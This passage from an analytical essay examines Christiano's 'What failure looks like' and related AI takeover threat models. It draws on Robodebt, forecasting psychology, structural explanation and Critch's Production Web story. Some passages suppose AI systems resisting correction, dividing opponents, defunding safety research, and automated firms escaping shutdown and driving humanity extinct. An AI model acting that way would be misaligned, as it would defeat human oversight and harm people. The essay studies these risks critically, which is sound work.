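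How AI systems might oppose correction depends on how general they are. Clarke imagines an AI police service that tries to minimize complaints by the end of each day. It won't launch a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless, because that would take more than a day to work. It might still offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut the funding for research into better AI.

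Clarke uses the first three mechanisms to explain why people would depend more and more on AI even though some could see the danger, and the last two to explain why the result would be permanent. Shah agreed with this division and expected lock-in mainly because of dependency and opposition. The historical examples are better evidence for opposition than for dependency.

Climate change involves only the first three mechanisms. Companies profit from burning fossil fuels and lobby to continue. According to Clarke, five oil companies had spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010. Clarke also points out that the physical changes to the climate are irreversible. Delay can therefore make an error permanent if irreversible harm builds up in the meantime. For this to happen in Part I, AI systems that people can't remove would have to build up, which again raises the question of why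 people can't remove them.

Farming is the best example of dependency. Clarke argues that it made life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labour and a diet of fewer and starchier foods, though researchers still dispute the evidence about diet. Farming communities grew too large to live by hunting and gathering, and probably forgot some of the skills needed to do so. Nobody had to plot to keep them farming. But while they were stuck with farming in general, they could still improve their crops and methods. The commenter who discussed YouTube made the same point about AI.

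Clarke and Shah both thought New Zealand was a close analogy. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They mostly welcomed early contact with the British, and trade made them better off at first. Tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so every tribe needed them, and the British took land in exchange. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. Later the British broke agreements about land, confiscated more under an 1863 law, and fought wars against the Māori. By 1872 the British had a great deal of control over the country's future.

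This is a convincing example of people losing control gradually, through bargains that each seemed sensible. But the loss became so hard to reverse because the British had their own goals and the means to enforce them, which makes them more like the influence-seekers of Part II than a system given a bad measure of success.

Clarke also describes a bad measure that was eventually found out. American police departments track crime with a system called CompStat, and officers' pay and promotion depend partly on its figures. By Clarke's account, it made cities much safer at first, but then officers began to record fewer crimes than people reported. In one year New York's official crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke suggested that AI might escape this kind of discovery, because outsiders can understand human institutions better than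 they understand machine learning systems. Shah objected that researchers can examine the inside of an AI system far more easily than the inside of a person's head, so replacing individual officers with AI might not make the police harder to understand. Clarke conceded this but thought that institutions made up of AIs might be organized quite differently from human ones, and so be harder to understand.

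Opposition is therefore the only one of the five mechanisms that answers the third question by itself. The other four can delay correction and make it harder. Real cases can show how much delay they can cause.

### A documented case: Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a computerized system for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data, so it can't show how a trained AI system would behave. But official inquiries have examined it closely enough to answer all three questions.

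The Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits, designed and ran the scheme. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the scheme began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It was part of a package of measures that the government expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, with most of the savings coming from the scheme.

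The department wrongly treated average income as proof of debt. Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, but the department took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits. The system spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned $1,000 in each, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed.

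Before Robodebt, staff used mismatches with the tax data only as a reason to look at a file. They checked about 20,000 files a year and contacted the employer if the recipient couldn't explain the difference. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The pilots had shown that only about 40% of recipients made contact at all. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

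Several people tried to correct the error, and the inquiries show where each attempt failed. In late 2014, lawyers at another department, Social Services, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The Department of Human Services' own analysis that year found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. By early March, they had removed averaging from the description of the proposal and written that the proposal needed no legislation. The cabinet approved it in that form.

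The government had a second chance to correct the error when the scheme went online. By January 2017 newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts, and the country's main body for welfare charities had explained to the minister what was wrong with averaging. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Ministers instead insisted that nothing had changed and attacked the people who complained.

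The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, also began an inquiry that January, and the department paused the online system to make improvements. Social Services gave the Ombudsman new legal advice in favour of averaging but at first withheld the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, officials handed it over with the false explanation that the scheme had since changed. In April the Ombudsman found that the system complied with the law, and the department restarted it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal.

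The Ombudsman missed the error, and other checks also failed to correct it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions, ruled that averaging was unlawful, The Canberra Times reported, but the scheme continued for more than two years. The government also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme's problems, but never took delivery of its critical report.

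In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the Australian government, found that parts of Robodebt's averaging process broke the law. This led the government to announce two months later that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. A government statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, instead credits a Federal Court ruling from late 2019. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all the affected debts to zero. The New Daily (2023) reported that by then the government had wrongly taken more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

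The error lasted about five years from the first legal warning and three from the full launch, but Clarke's mechanisms did little to prolong it. Ministers wanted savings, and officials wanted to please them. The department had no rival to fall behind, and the software did not resist correction. The department could have gone back to checking files by hand, and it had to take on many extra staff anyway because the online system worked so badly. People did argue about whether the scheme was legal, but partly because officials had hidden the evidence.

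Dantzig's diet is a poor guide to how quickly people correct a system that acts on others, because Dantzig would have had to drink the vinegar himself. Robodebt's mistakes harmed people who had no power to stop it, while those who could stop it had reasons not to look for mistakes.

But the error was corrected, because the Solicitor-General and the court could compare the scheme with a law that the department couldn't rewrite, and the government obeyed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) could recommend repairs for particular failures because it knew where they had happened. It proposed a legal duty for officials to help the Ombudsman, a way to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and a body to audit automated decisions. If Christiano told Part I in this much detail, he would have to explain how the courts fail as well. For example, judges might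 depend on AI systems for their evidence, or they might rule against an agency whose systems keep running anyway.

One successful correction is weak evidence that correction usually succeeds. Governments hold inquiries into errors that someone has exposed, so the errors that nobody exposed are missing from the record. Robodebt's correction was also slow. Christiano thought people might have only about a year in which they could still act, and a legal challenge that took as long as Robodebt's would come four years too late.

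## Whether transformative change can be foreseen in detail

The royal commissioner could name the department, the decision and the failed checks behind Robodebt because she was writing after it had ended. Nobody can write that kind of report about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. One defence of *What failure looks like* builds on this point by comparing AI to the industrial revolution. In 1760 no one in England could have described the cotton mills of Manchester, the hours that children would work in them, or the cholera that would spread through the workers' housing. A critic would still have been wrong to dismiss a correct warning that machines would do great harm just because it lacked these details.

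The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that missing detail makes a forecast false, but it is less useful for deciding which forecasts to believe. Another person in 1760 could have warned, just as vaguely, that machines would leave England permanently poorer, and would have been wrong. Neither warning had any detail, so a listener would have needed some other way to choose between them.

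In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the researchers behind the thesis of gradual disempowerment, said that the English aristocracy of the same period owned all the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly had no share in the new wealth. An aristocrat could have understood the danger without foreseeing the mills, or any names or dates. He could have predicted that his family's power would shrink if most wealth came from something other than land, because that power came from owning the main source of wealth.

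### What Popper and MacIntyre prove

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that nobody can foresee the course of history. He directed it at what he called historicism, the view that history follows laws from which people can predict its future, and Karl Marx was one of his main targets. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

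1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that works like theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails, because it needs such a theory.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper defended this step by arguing that people can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow, because then they would have discovered it today. He also said he had a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were limited. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food and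 controlling population.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that nobody knows yet, step 2 doesn't prove that people will discover anything important. The article also mentions the less radical reply that people can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Similarly, someone can expect AI systems to run companies without knowing how engineers will build those systems.

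In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper (1957) accepted that social scientists can predict that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions", as economists do. His argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them.

Popper's argument doesn't refute Christiano's story, because the story is a conditional prediction, which Popper allowed. It describes what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. Estimating how likely the catastrophe is also requires estimating the chance that people will fail, which depends on what researchers discover. Popper's argument makes it equally hard to describe the harm in advance and to rule out a remedy.

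A prediction can also change what people know. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn what was wrong with capitalism and change their practices to prevent a revolution. Christiano's forecast could likewise turn out false if engineers read it and trained their systems differently.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a fuller account of why human affairs are hard to predict in *After Virtue* (1981). Course notes from Pandu College list his four sources of unpredictability. The first is radical conceptual innovation, which is close to Popper's point. MacIntyre imagines someone in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, this person would have to describe a wheel, and would thereby invent it. Second, people can't predict their own decisions before they make them. Third, social life resembles a game in which the players all try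 to anticipate one another. Fourth, a small accident, such as a leader catching a cold, can change a country's history.

These sources of unpredictability excuse some of the gaps that Ngo found. Nobody could predict which "local shock" would set off a crash, because shocks are often accidents. How well influence-seeking systems would cooperate is also hard to predict, because each system's choice would depend on what it expected the others to do.

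But MacIntyre thought that some of social life was predictable. *After Virtue* describes what makes it so, including schedules, statistical regularities and some regularities of cause and effect. For example, people know that more colds occur in winter, even though they don't know who will catch one. MacIntyre also held that people can explain events they couldn't have predicted.

Defenders of Christiano shouldn't want a much stronger conclusion than this. In an earlier paper, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre argued that scientific explanation needs a type of predictability that the subjects of social science don't have, so attempts to explain them scientifically are bound to fail. But Christiano himself claims that institutions favour goals they can measure, and that things which seek influence come to dominate the systems they belong to. If nobody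 can support such general claims about society, then Christiano has an excuse for leaving out the details but no reason to expect a bad outcome.

Two replies to MacIntyre's paper appeared in the same year. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected his position and noted that it would make any social science impossible. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of it but thought MacIntyre could make his case without mentioning unpredictability. Taylor argued that many human events are unpredictable because how people interpret themselves is part of what those events are. Part I of *What failure looks like* may contain an example, since whether a reform movement forms depends partly on whether people come to see themselves as having lost control. Christiano expects them to disagree about that.

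### What detail does to probability

Christiano's own remark about precise visions of catastrophe rests on the conjunction rule of probability instead of the growth of knowledge. Under this rule, adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often break the rule.

For one of their experiments, in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates, which reduces the effect of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension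 alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters therefore rated the more detailed event more than three times as likely, although adding a detail can't make an event more likely.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect in other predictions for 1983. They asked students at the University of British Columbia the flood question and the forecasters in Istanbul the oil question.

| Event alone | Average estimate | Event with a possible cause | Average estimate |
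|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |
| A flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causing a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| A 30% drop in US oil consumption | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% drop in consumption | 0.36% |

A further experiment suggests that the causal link misleads people. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer was chosen by 58%. When the question was instead about one man's heart attack and another, unrelated man's age, only 29% of a separate group made the same mistake.

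No forecaster in Istanbul answered both questions, so none contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may also have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked. If so, the group asked only about the suspension guessed too low, because its estimate should have covered every possible cause, including an invasion of Poland. The experiment can't show how much of the gap came from this group guessing too low and how much from the other group guessing too high.

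Someone who reads a detailed scenario of an AI takeover may become too confident that people will lose control, while someone who hears only that people might lose control may be too dismissive because they can't think of how it would happen. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but that people who rely mainly on them to judge probability can go badly wrong.

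They also warned that scenarios make an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A defender of Christiano could say that keeping control of AI is a careful plan, and that people underestimate how many ways it could fail. In his first comment on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai similarly thought that AI risk could come about in enough different ways (was "disjunctive enough") that no single story might cover most of it.

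But a critic can use the same warning against Christiano. A court, a regulator, an engineer or a rival company might each correct an error, and people lose control for good only if all these attempts fail. Readers who find Christiano's account of failed repairs convincing may be giving too little weight to the many ways a repair could succeed.

### Five paths to the same outcome

Suppose there are five ways in which people could permanently lose control of AI, that at most one of them can happen, and that each has a 4% chance. The total chance of losing control is then 20%. A story about one of these ways has a 4% chance of coming true. If the writer adds that it will begin in a particular country, and there is a one in four chance of that, the story's chance falls to 1%. A critic could correctly call the story very unlikely, but the chance of losing control would still be 20%.

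This is a sound defence against anyone who rejects the danger because a particular story is improbable. But it assumes that each path has a 4% chance. A sceptic who gives each of the five paths a 0.1% chance gets a total of 0.5%. Inventing five more paths wouldn't answer this sceptic, because each would also need evidence.

The defender needs a reason to believe in the individual paths, or in something that makes them lead to the same outcome. An engineer might warn that a bridge will fall and list a storm, a flood, a heavy lorry and a very cold night as possible causes, without being able to say which it will be. Every bridge faces such events, so the list alone gives no particular reason to expect this one to fall. The list becomes alarming if she has found a deep crack in the main girder, because any of these events could then bring the bridge down.

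Christiano's equivalent of the crack is the condition at the end of *What failure looks like*, that machine learning routinely produces influence-seekers and people can't select against them. Suppose this condition has a 25% chance of being true. If it is true, each of the five paths has a 16% chance, so the total chance that people lose control is 80%. If it is false, none of the paths can happen. The overall chance of losing control is again 20% (25% of 80%), and each path again has a 4% chance.

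But now all the paths depend on the same condition. If researchers found good evidence that the condition was only 5% likely to be true, the total would drop from 20% to 4%. If they closed off just one path, the total would drop only to 16%, and it would drop less if the influence-seekers could switch to another path. So evidence about the condition matters much more than evidence about any one story. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often influence-seekers would appear.

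A broad forecast can also be harder to act on. Tversky and Kahneman compare a forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% with one that it will be between 3% and 12%. The broader forecast is more likely to be right, but the narrower one may be more useful to somebody who has to make plans. Similarly, the lack of detail in "People will lose control of AI somehow" makes it more probable but harder to act on.

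### The chess analogy

Some people think the superior ability of AI systems would make the different paths end in the same outcome. They compare this to chess, in which a beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win.

The analogy comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to predict different moves for the two players, but he expects their game to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. Although there are an enormous number of such positions, the belief is testable, because Mr. G might win or draw.

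Yudkowsky also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. He was explaining what people can know about any process that steers towards a goal. He wrote this eleven years before Christiano's story, so it wasn't a defence of it.

He says the prediction about Kasparov works because, "within the confines of the chess board", he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and believes that Kasparov is strong enough to achieve it. So the prediction requires a known goal, known superiority and a fixed game, all of which are harder to establish for AI.

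Everyone knows that Kasparov wants to checkmate his opponent. In Part I, people also know what the AI systems are pursuing, because people chose the measures. Knowing that a police system is optimizing for fewer complaints is a reason to expect fewer complaints, but not by itself a reason to expect that people will be unable to change the system. In Part II, nobody knows the systems' ultimate goals, so the prediction depends on Christiano's argument that influence is useful for a wide variety of goals.

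In the example of the drive to the airport, the outcome depends on the driver's goal. An AI system that was trying to do what people wanted would also act in ways they couldn't predict, but it would produce a result they wanted. So being unable to foresee what a more capable system will do is not by itself a reason to expect a bad result.

Chess also has a clear definition of winning, but it is less clear what it means for humanity to lose control of its future. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, raised this problem in a note on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that complex states and slavery should follow, and that nobody seems to have chosen the modern world either. If people never controlled the future, they can't lose control of it in that sense.

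Garfinkel suggested three clearer versions of the worry. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future for the first time. He added that any of these could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. Someone who adds up the chances of several paths has to decide which of these outcomes the paths lead to, because otherwise the total combines the chances of different events.

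Kasparov had shown his superiority by repeatedly beating strong players from an equal starting position. But a grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker opponent, and AI systems would also start at a disadvantage, because people control the armies, the power stations and the buildings that house the computers. Predicting the winner requires knowing how much better the AI systems are and how much of this control people will have given up. Ngo's question about whether AI systems would need to control armies is partly about this initial disadvantage. Christiano answers that people will hand over control gradually because the systems are useful.

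Chess also has only two sides, whereas Christiano describes millions of systems with different goals. Poker may be a better comparison. If a beginner plays five experts, an observer can predict that the beginner will lose his money without knowing which expert will win it. The experts don't have to cooperate for this to happen, which answers some of Ngo's doubts about coordination. But the prediction fails if one of the experts is playing on the beginner's behalf, or if the beginner can leave the table while he still has some money.

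The beginner can leave the game, but its rules are fixed for both players. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. People don't have this assurance outside a game, where a more capable AI system might do something they never considered. But they also have more options there. They can refuse to deploy a system, change the law or use one AI system to watch another, whereas Mr. G can't change the rules when he is losing.

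A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* thought it unremarkable that you can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The commenter said you can recognize such a system by watching it, because it keeps producing the same result by different actions. People have often watched thermostats hold a temperature and Kasparov win at chess, but there is no record of earlier societies losing control to AI, so a forecast about AI has to rely more heavily on an argument about how the systems work.

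### Risks that are hard to analyse

People who say that nobody could foresee the details admit that the risk is hard to analyse, and critics can reply that this difficulty might explain why the worry has lasted. In another note, Garfinkel observed that people who study existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. His example was the ranking of risks in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord called the case for AI risk "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

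Garfinkel's explanation is that when people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they might reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of ending badly by default. If they could study it properly, there would be about a 90% chance that they would become less worried. They can study only some risks this way, so they remain worried about the others.

A risk can rank high on a list of concerns partly because nobody has been able to analyse it. Suppose researchers start by giving each of ten risks a 10% chance of being a real danger, and exactly one of them is. They analyse five, find them all harmless, and stop worrying about them. The other five stay at the top of the list because researchers can't analyse them, even though four of those are harmless too.

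Garfinkel compared AI with climate change, where researchers can draw on tested models and evidence from past changes in temperature. He thought researchers studying AI risk had loose analogies, abstract arguments with ambiguous concepts, one imperfect precedent in human evolution, and observations of systems very unlike future ones, such as a system that learns to play video games. Researchers can now study far more capable systems, so some parts of the risk should be easier to analyse than when he wrote.

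He didn't conclude that people were wrong to worry. A person can expect that clearer thinking would probably show the risk to be small, and still put more effort into it than into other risks, because there is a small chance it would prove much worse. In the example, the researchers should raise their estimate for each of the five remaining risks to 20%, because the one real danger must be among them.

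People's estimates of the risk depend on the probability they start with. Garfinkel thought that some people start near a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone and want evidence that it won't, while others, including him, start with a low probability and need arguments to raise it. When a risk is hard to analyse, the evidence can't move either group very far. So years of worry among thoughtful people are only weak evidence that Christiano's story is true, since they might have kept worrying even if it were false. The critics' doubts could have lasted for the same reason.

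### Which omissions the defence excuses

A climate scientist can explain that higher temperatures will raise the sea level because water expands as it warms and melting ice on land adds to the sea. She can't say which town will flood in 2060. People don't think less of her forecast for that, but they would if she couldn't explain why the sea should rise.

By this standard, Christiano doesn't have to say which company's system fails first, in what year, or what shock sets it off. The conjunction rule and MacIntyre's point about accidents are good reasons to leave out these details, but not to leave out an explanation of why people would lose control whatever the details turned out to be.

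Ngo's complaint about the crash in Part II covers both kinds of omission. Nobody in 2019 could have said in detail what the automated systems would be doing before they failed. But the case for expecting a catastrophe depends partly on what makes a shock impossible to recover from and why influence-seekers with a lot to lose would let the crash happen. Wei Dai's suggestions about why the systems might defect show that someone can supply such a motive without predicting names or dates.

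## Explaining an outcome by structure instead of by agents

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel (a different person from Ben Garfinkel) gave the example of a fox eating a rabbit. One explanation of the rabbit's death is that it came within reach of a particular fox at a particular moment. Another is that there were a lot of foxes in the area. Alan Garfinkel thought the second explanation was usually better, even though it leaves out which fox ate the rabbit. If the rabbit had taken a different path that day, it would have escaped that fox, but another would probably have caught it.

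Suppose there are 60 foxes and each independently has a 5% chance of catching the rabbit over a season. The rabbit has about a 95% chance of dying. Shooting any one fox hardly changes this figure, but shooting 54 brings it down to about 26%. Someone who wants to protect rabbits needs to know how many foxes there are but doesn't need to tell them apart.

Defenders of *What failure looks like* can argue in the same way. According to the comparison with England in 1760, Christiano didn't have to name the systems that fail, because nobody could know their names. The structural defence makes the stronger claim that the names would make no difference, because if one company hadn't deployed a dangerous system, a competitor would have. This structural explanation would attribute the outcome to the arrangement of positions and incentives rather than to the choices of particular agents.

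### How a structure can explain an event

*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, by the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2015), discusses another of Alan Garfinkel's examples. A teacher with 50 students decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes a thoughtful and original exam and gets the A, because hers is the best exam and the teacher has only one A to give. The exam's being thoughtful and original can't be the whole reason, since some of her classmates may have written such exams too. The teacher's rule explains why exactly one student got an A, but explaining why it was Mary also requires the fact that her exam was the best.

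Haslanger's own example is a treat inside a ball that she throws for her dog. The ball rolls down a hill into a gully. To explain why the treat is in the gully, it is better to talk about the ball than to trace the treat's path through the air, because the treat would have ended up there even if she had thrown the ball higher or the wind had been stronger. Haslanger calls this kind of explanation more stable. She adds that the treat probably wouldn't have reached the gully if she had put it in a cube.

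She then applies the idea to society, with a case that draws on the work of Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd. Larry and Lisa are equally talented and experienced, and neither is prejudiced about who should look after children. They have a baby in a place where they can't afford decent childcare and where women earn on average 75% of what men earn, so it makes sense for Lisa, rather than Larry, to cut back on work. Many other couples do the same, so employers come to expect women to leave and offer them worse jobs, which gives the next couple the same reason to make that choice.

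Haslanger can leave out Lisa's upbringing and tastes, because a woman with a quite different personality would probably make the same choice in Lisa's position. But she does specify that position, including the price of childcare, the pay gap, the lack of pay for housework and the way divorce law divides wealth. A government could change any of these, and researchers could then check whether women's choices changed too.

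It may seem odd to call a structure a cause, since a structure doesn't push anyone. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit address a general form of this puzzle in *Program Explanation* (1990). Suppose water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. A particular group of molecules broke the glass by striking it, and the temperature didn't strike anything. But water that hot was almost certain to contain molecules moving fast enough to break the glass, and if one group hadn't broken it, another would have. Jackson and Pettit call explaining the crack by the temperature a program explanation. They compare the temperature to a computer program, which guarantees that certain things happen even though the machine's circuits carry them out.

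Philosophers still disagree about the details. Haslanger finds Jackson and Pettit's account of program explanation inadequate, and Lauren Ross, who builds on Haslanger, treats social structure as a causal constraint. But the flask example helps sort out Ngo's complaints about the crash in Part II. The "local shock" corresponds to the molecules that broke the glass, which Christiano needn't identify. The conditions that make a shock impossible to recover from correspond to the heat of the water and the thickness of the glass, which anyone who explains the crack by the temperature should be able to give.

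### Risks without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for structural explanation in AI policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), published a month before Christiano's *What failure looks like*. People usually divided the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both categories focused attention on the last step before the harm. They wanted policymakers to also ask how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect what people do with AI.

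Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the outbreak of the First World War as an example. European armies depended on railways with interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilize completely or not at all. On one prominent view, this helped cause the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute this view, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. They also compare structural risks to avalanches, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They argue that in many situations, changing what one agent does would not change the level of risk much.

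Their most detailed example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

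This explanation is structural, and it names the company, the system and the bad decision, so a structural explanation doesn't have to leave them out. But the Uber case alone can't show that the names make no difference. That would require checking whether engineers at other companies under similar pressure also switched off the brakes.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post to which Jess Whittlestone contributed, says that one could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but that this category "would have vague boundaries". The post also describes one of the ideas in this discussion as essentially the same as Andrew Critch's concept of a robust agent-agnostic process.

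### Critch's Production Web

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch, an AI researcher, introduced the concept in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), with help from Thomas Krendl Gilbert.

Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust, because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic, because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that to keep one person away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of going. He suspects that AI risk is similar, and that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not be enough.

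His main example is a story he calls the Production Web, about automated companies. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to make software that advises managers, and the managers find that the software can manage their staff for them. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, because companies without it start to fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another and with manufacturers that use robots, until they can operate without any company outside this group. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, and within a few years machines replace all the human workers at most of these companies.

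At first this goes well for people. The workers get generous retirement packages, and everyone can buy plenty of cheap goods. Each company more or less tries to maximize production in its industry, but its actual objectives are encoded in a large, opaque network that someone trained during the early software boom. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. The boards of directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts are little help, because competition law judges companies by the welfare of consumers, and consumers are doing well.

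By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are bad for them, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer need to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humanity dies out.

Critch then changes some of the details. He tells three slow versions of the story and adds a fast one.

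| Version | What companies automate first | What happens to banking | How governments respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' work, then engineers' | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | They can't follow what the companies are doing |
| Engineering first | Engineers' work, then managers' | As in the management-first version | As in the management-first version |
| Banks adapt | Managers' work | Some banks automate and keep the companies as customers | They demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom |
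| Flash economy | Bargaining between businesses | Automated organizations trade in a new digital currency | They are slow to act because the changes seem beneficial |

In the version where banks adapt, countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but governments can't find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. The flash economy develops much faster. Within a year, automated organizations are building 100,000 free houses a day, and early in the second year they send armed drones to encourage heads of state to give up nuclear weapons. Three of the organizations later agree to divide the Earth among themselves. All four versions end in human extinction.

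Critch thinks the endings are the same because the same competitive pressure to produce operates in every version. He describes this pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that, like a thermostat, keeps a process on course. Even if managers keep their jobs longer in one version, competition eventually replaces them, because companies with faster machines do better. He thinks someone who finds such a loop can predict or intervene in some features of the future without knowing how they will come about. He also thinks it is valuable, and arguably necessary, both to try to give every AI system strong preferences against human extinction and to reduce the competitive pressure.

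Gilbert, who comments on the forum as tkgilbert, explains "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles, such as producer and consumer. He thinks we should understand this kind of failure by looking at the whole market rather than at what particular firms may do. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, what role regulation plays, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. He thinks the most likely path to disaster is a market failure that may call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

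Gilbert's questions about structure are also requests for detail. A market with strong unions and an aggressive competition authority might produce a different ending, so under his interpretation a writer can leave out the firms' names but still has to describe the rules they operate under.

### Which details make no difference

A writer may leave out a detail because it makes no difference to the outcome, or because nobody has worked out what difference it makes. Readers can't tell which from the omission alone. A writer who claims that a detail makes no difference has to show that the outcome stays the same when the detail changes. Until someone shows this, the account is still vague about that detail, even if it explains the outcome by structure.

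Readers can test any structural story by changing each detail the writer left open to other realistic values, including those least favourable to the story, and working out whether the ending changes. An ecologist can run this test on real foxes by removing some of them. For a story about the future, people have to rely on arguments, simulations and comparisons with similar cases.

Critch does part of this, and more of it than Christiano did. He shows that it needn't matter much whether companies automate managers or engineers first, and that the companies might escape control whether banks resist automation or join in, and whether the change takes years or months. He therefore answers the objection to the Production Web that banks would probably adapt.

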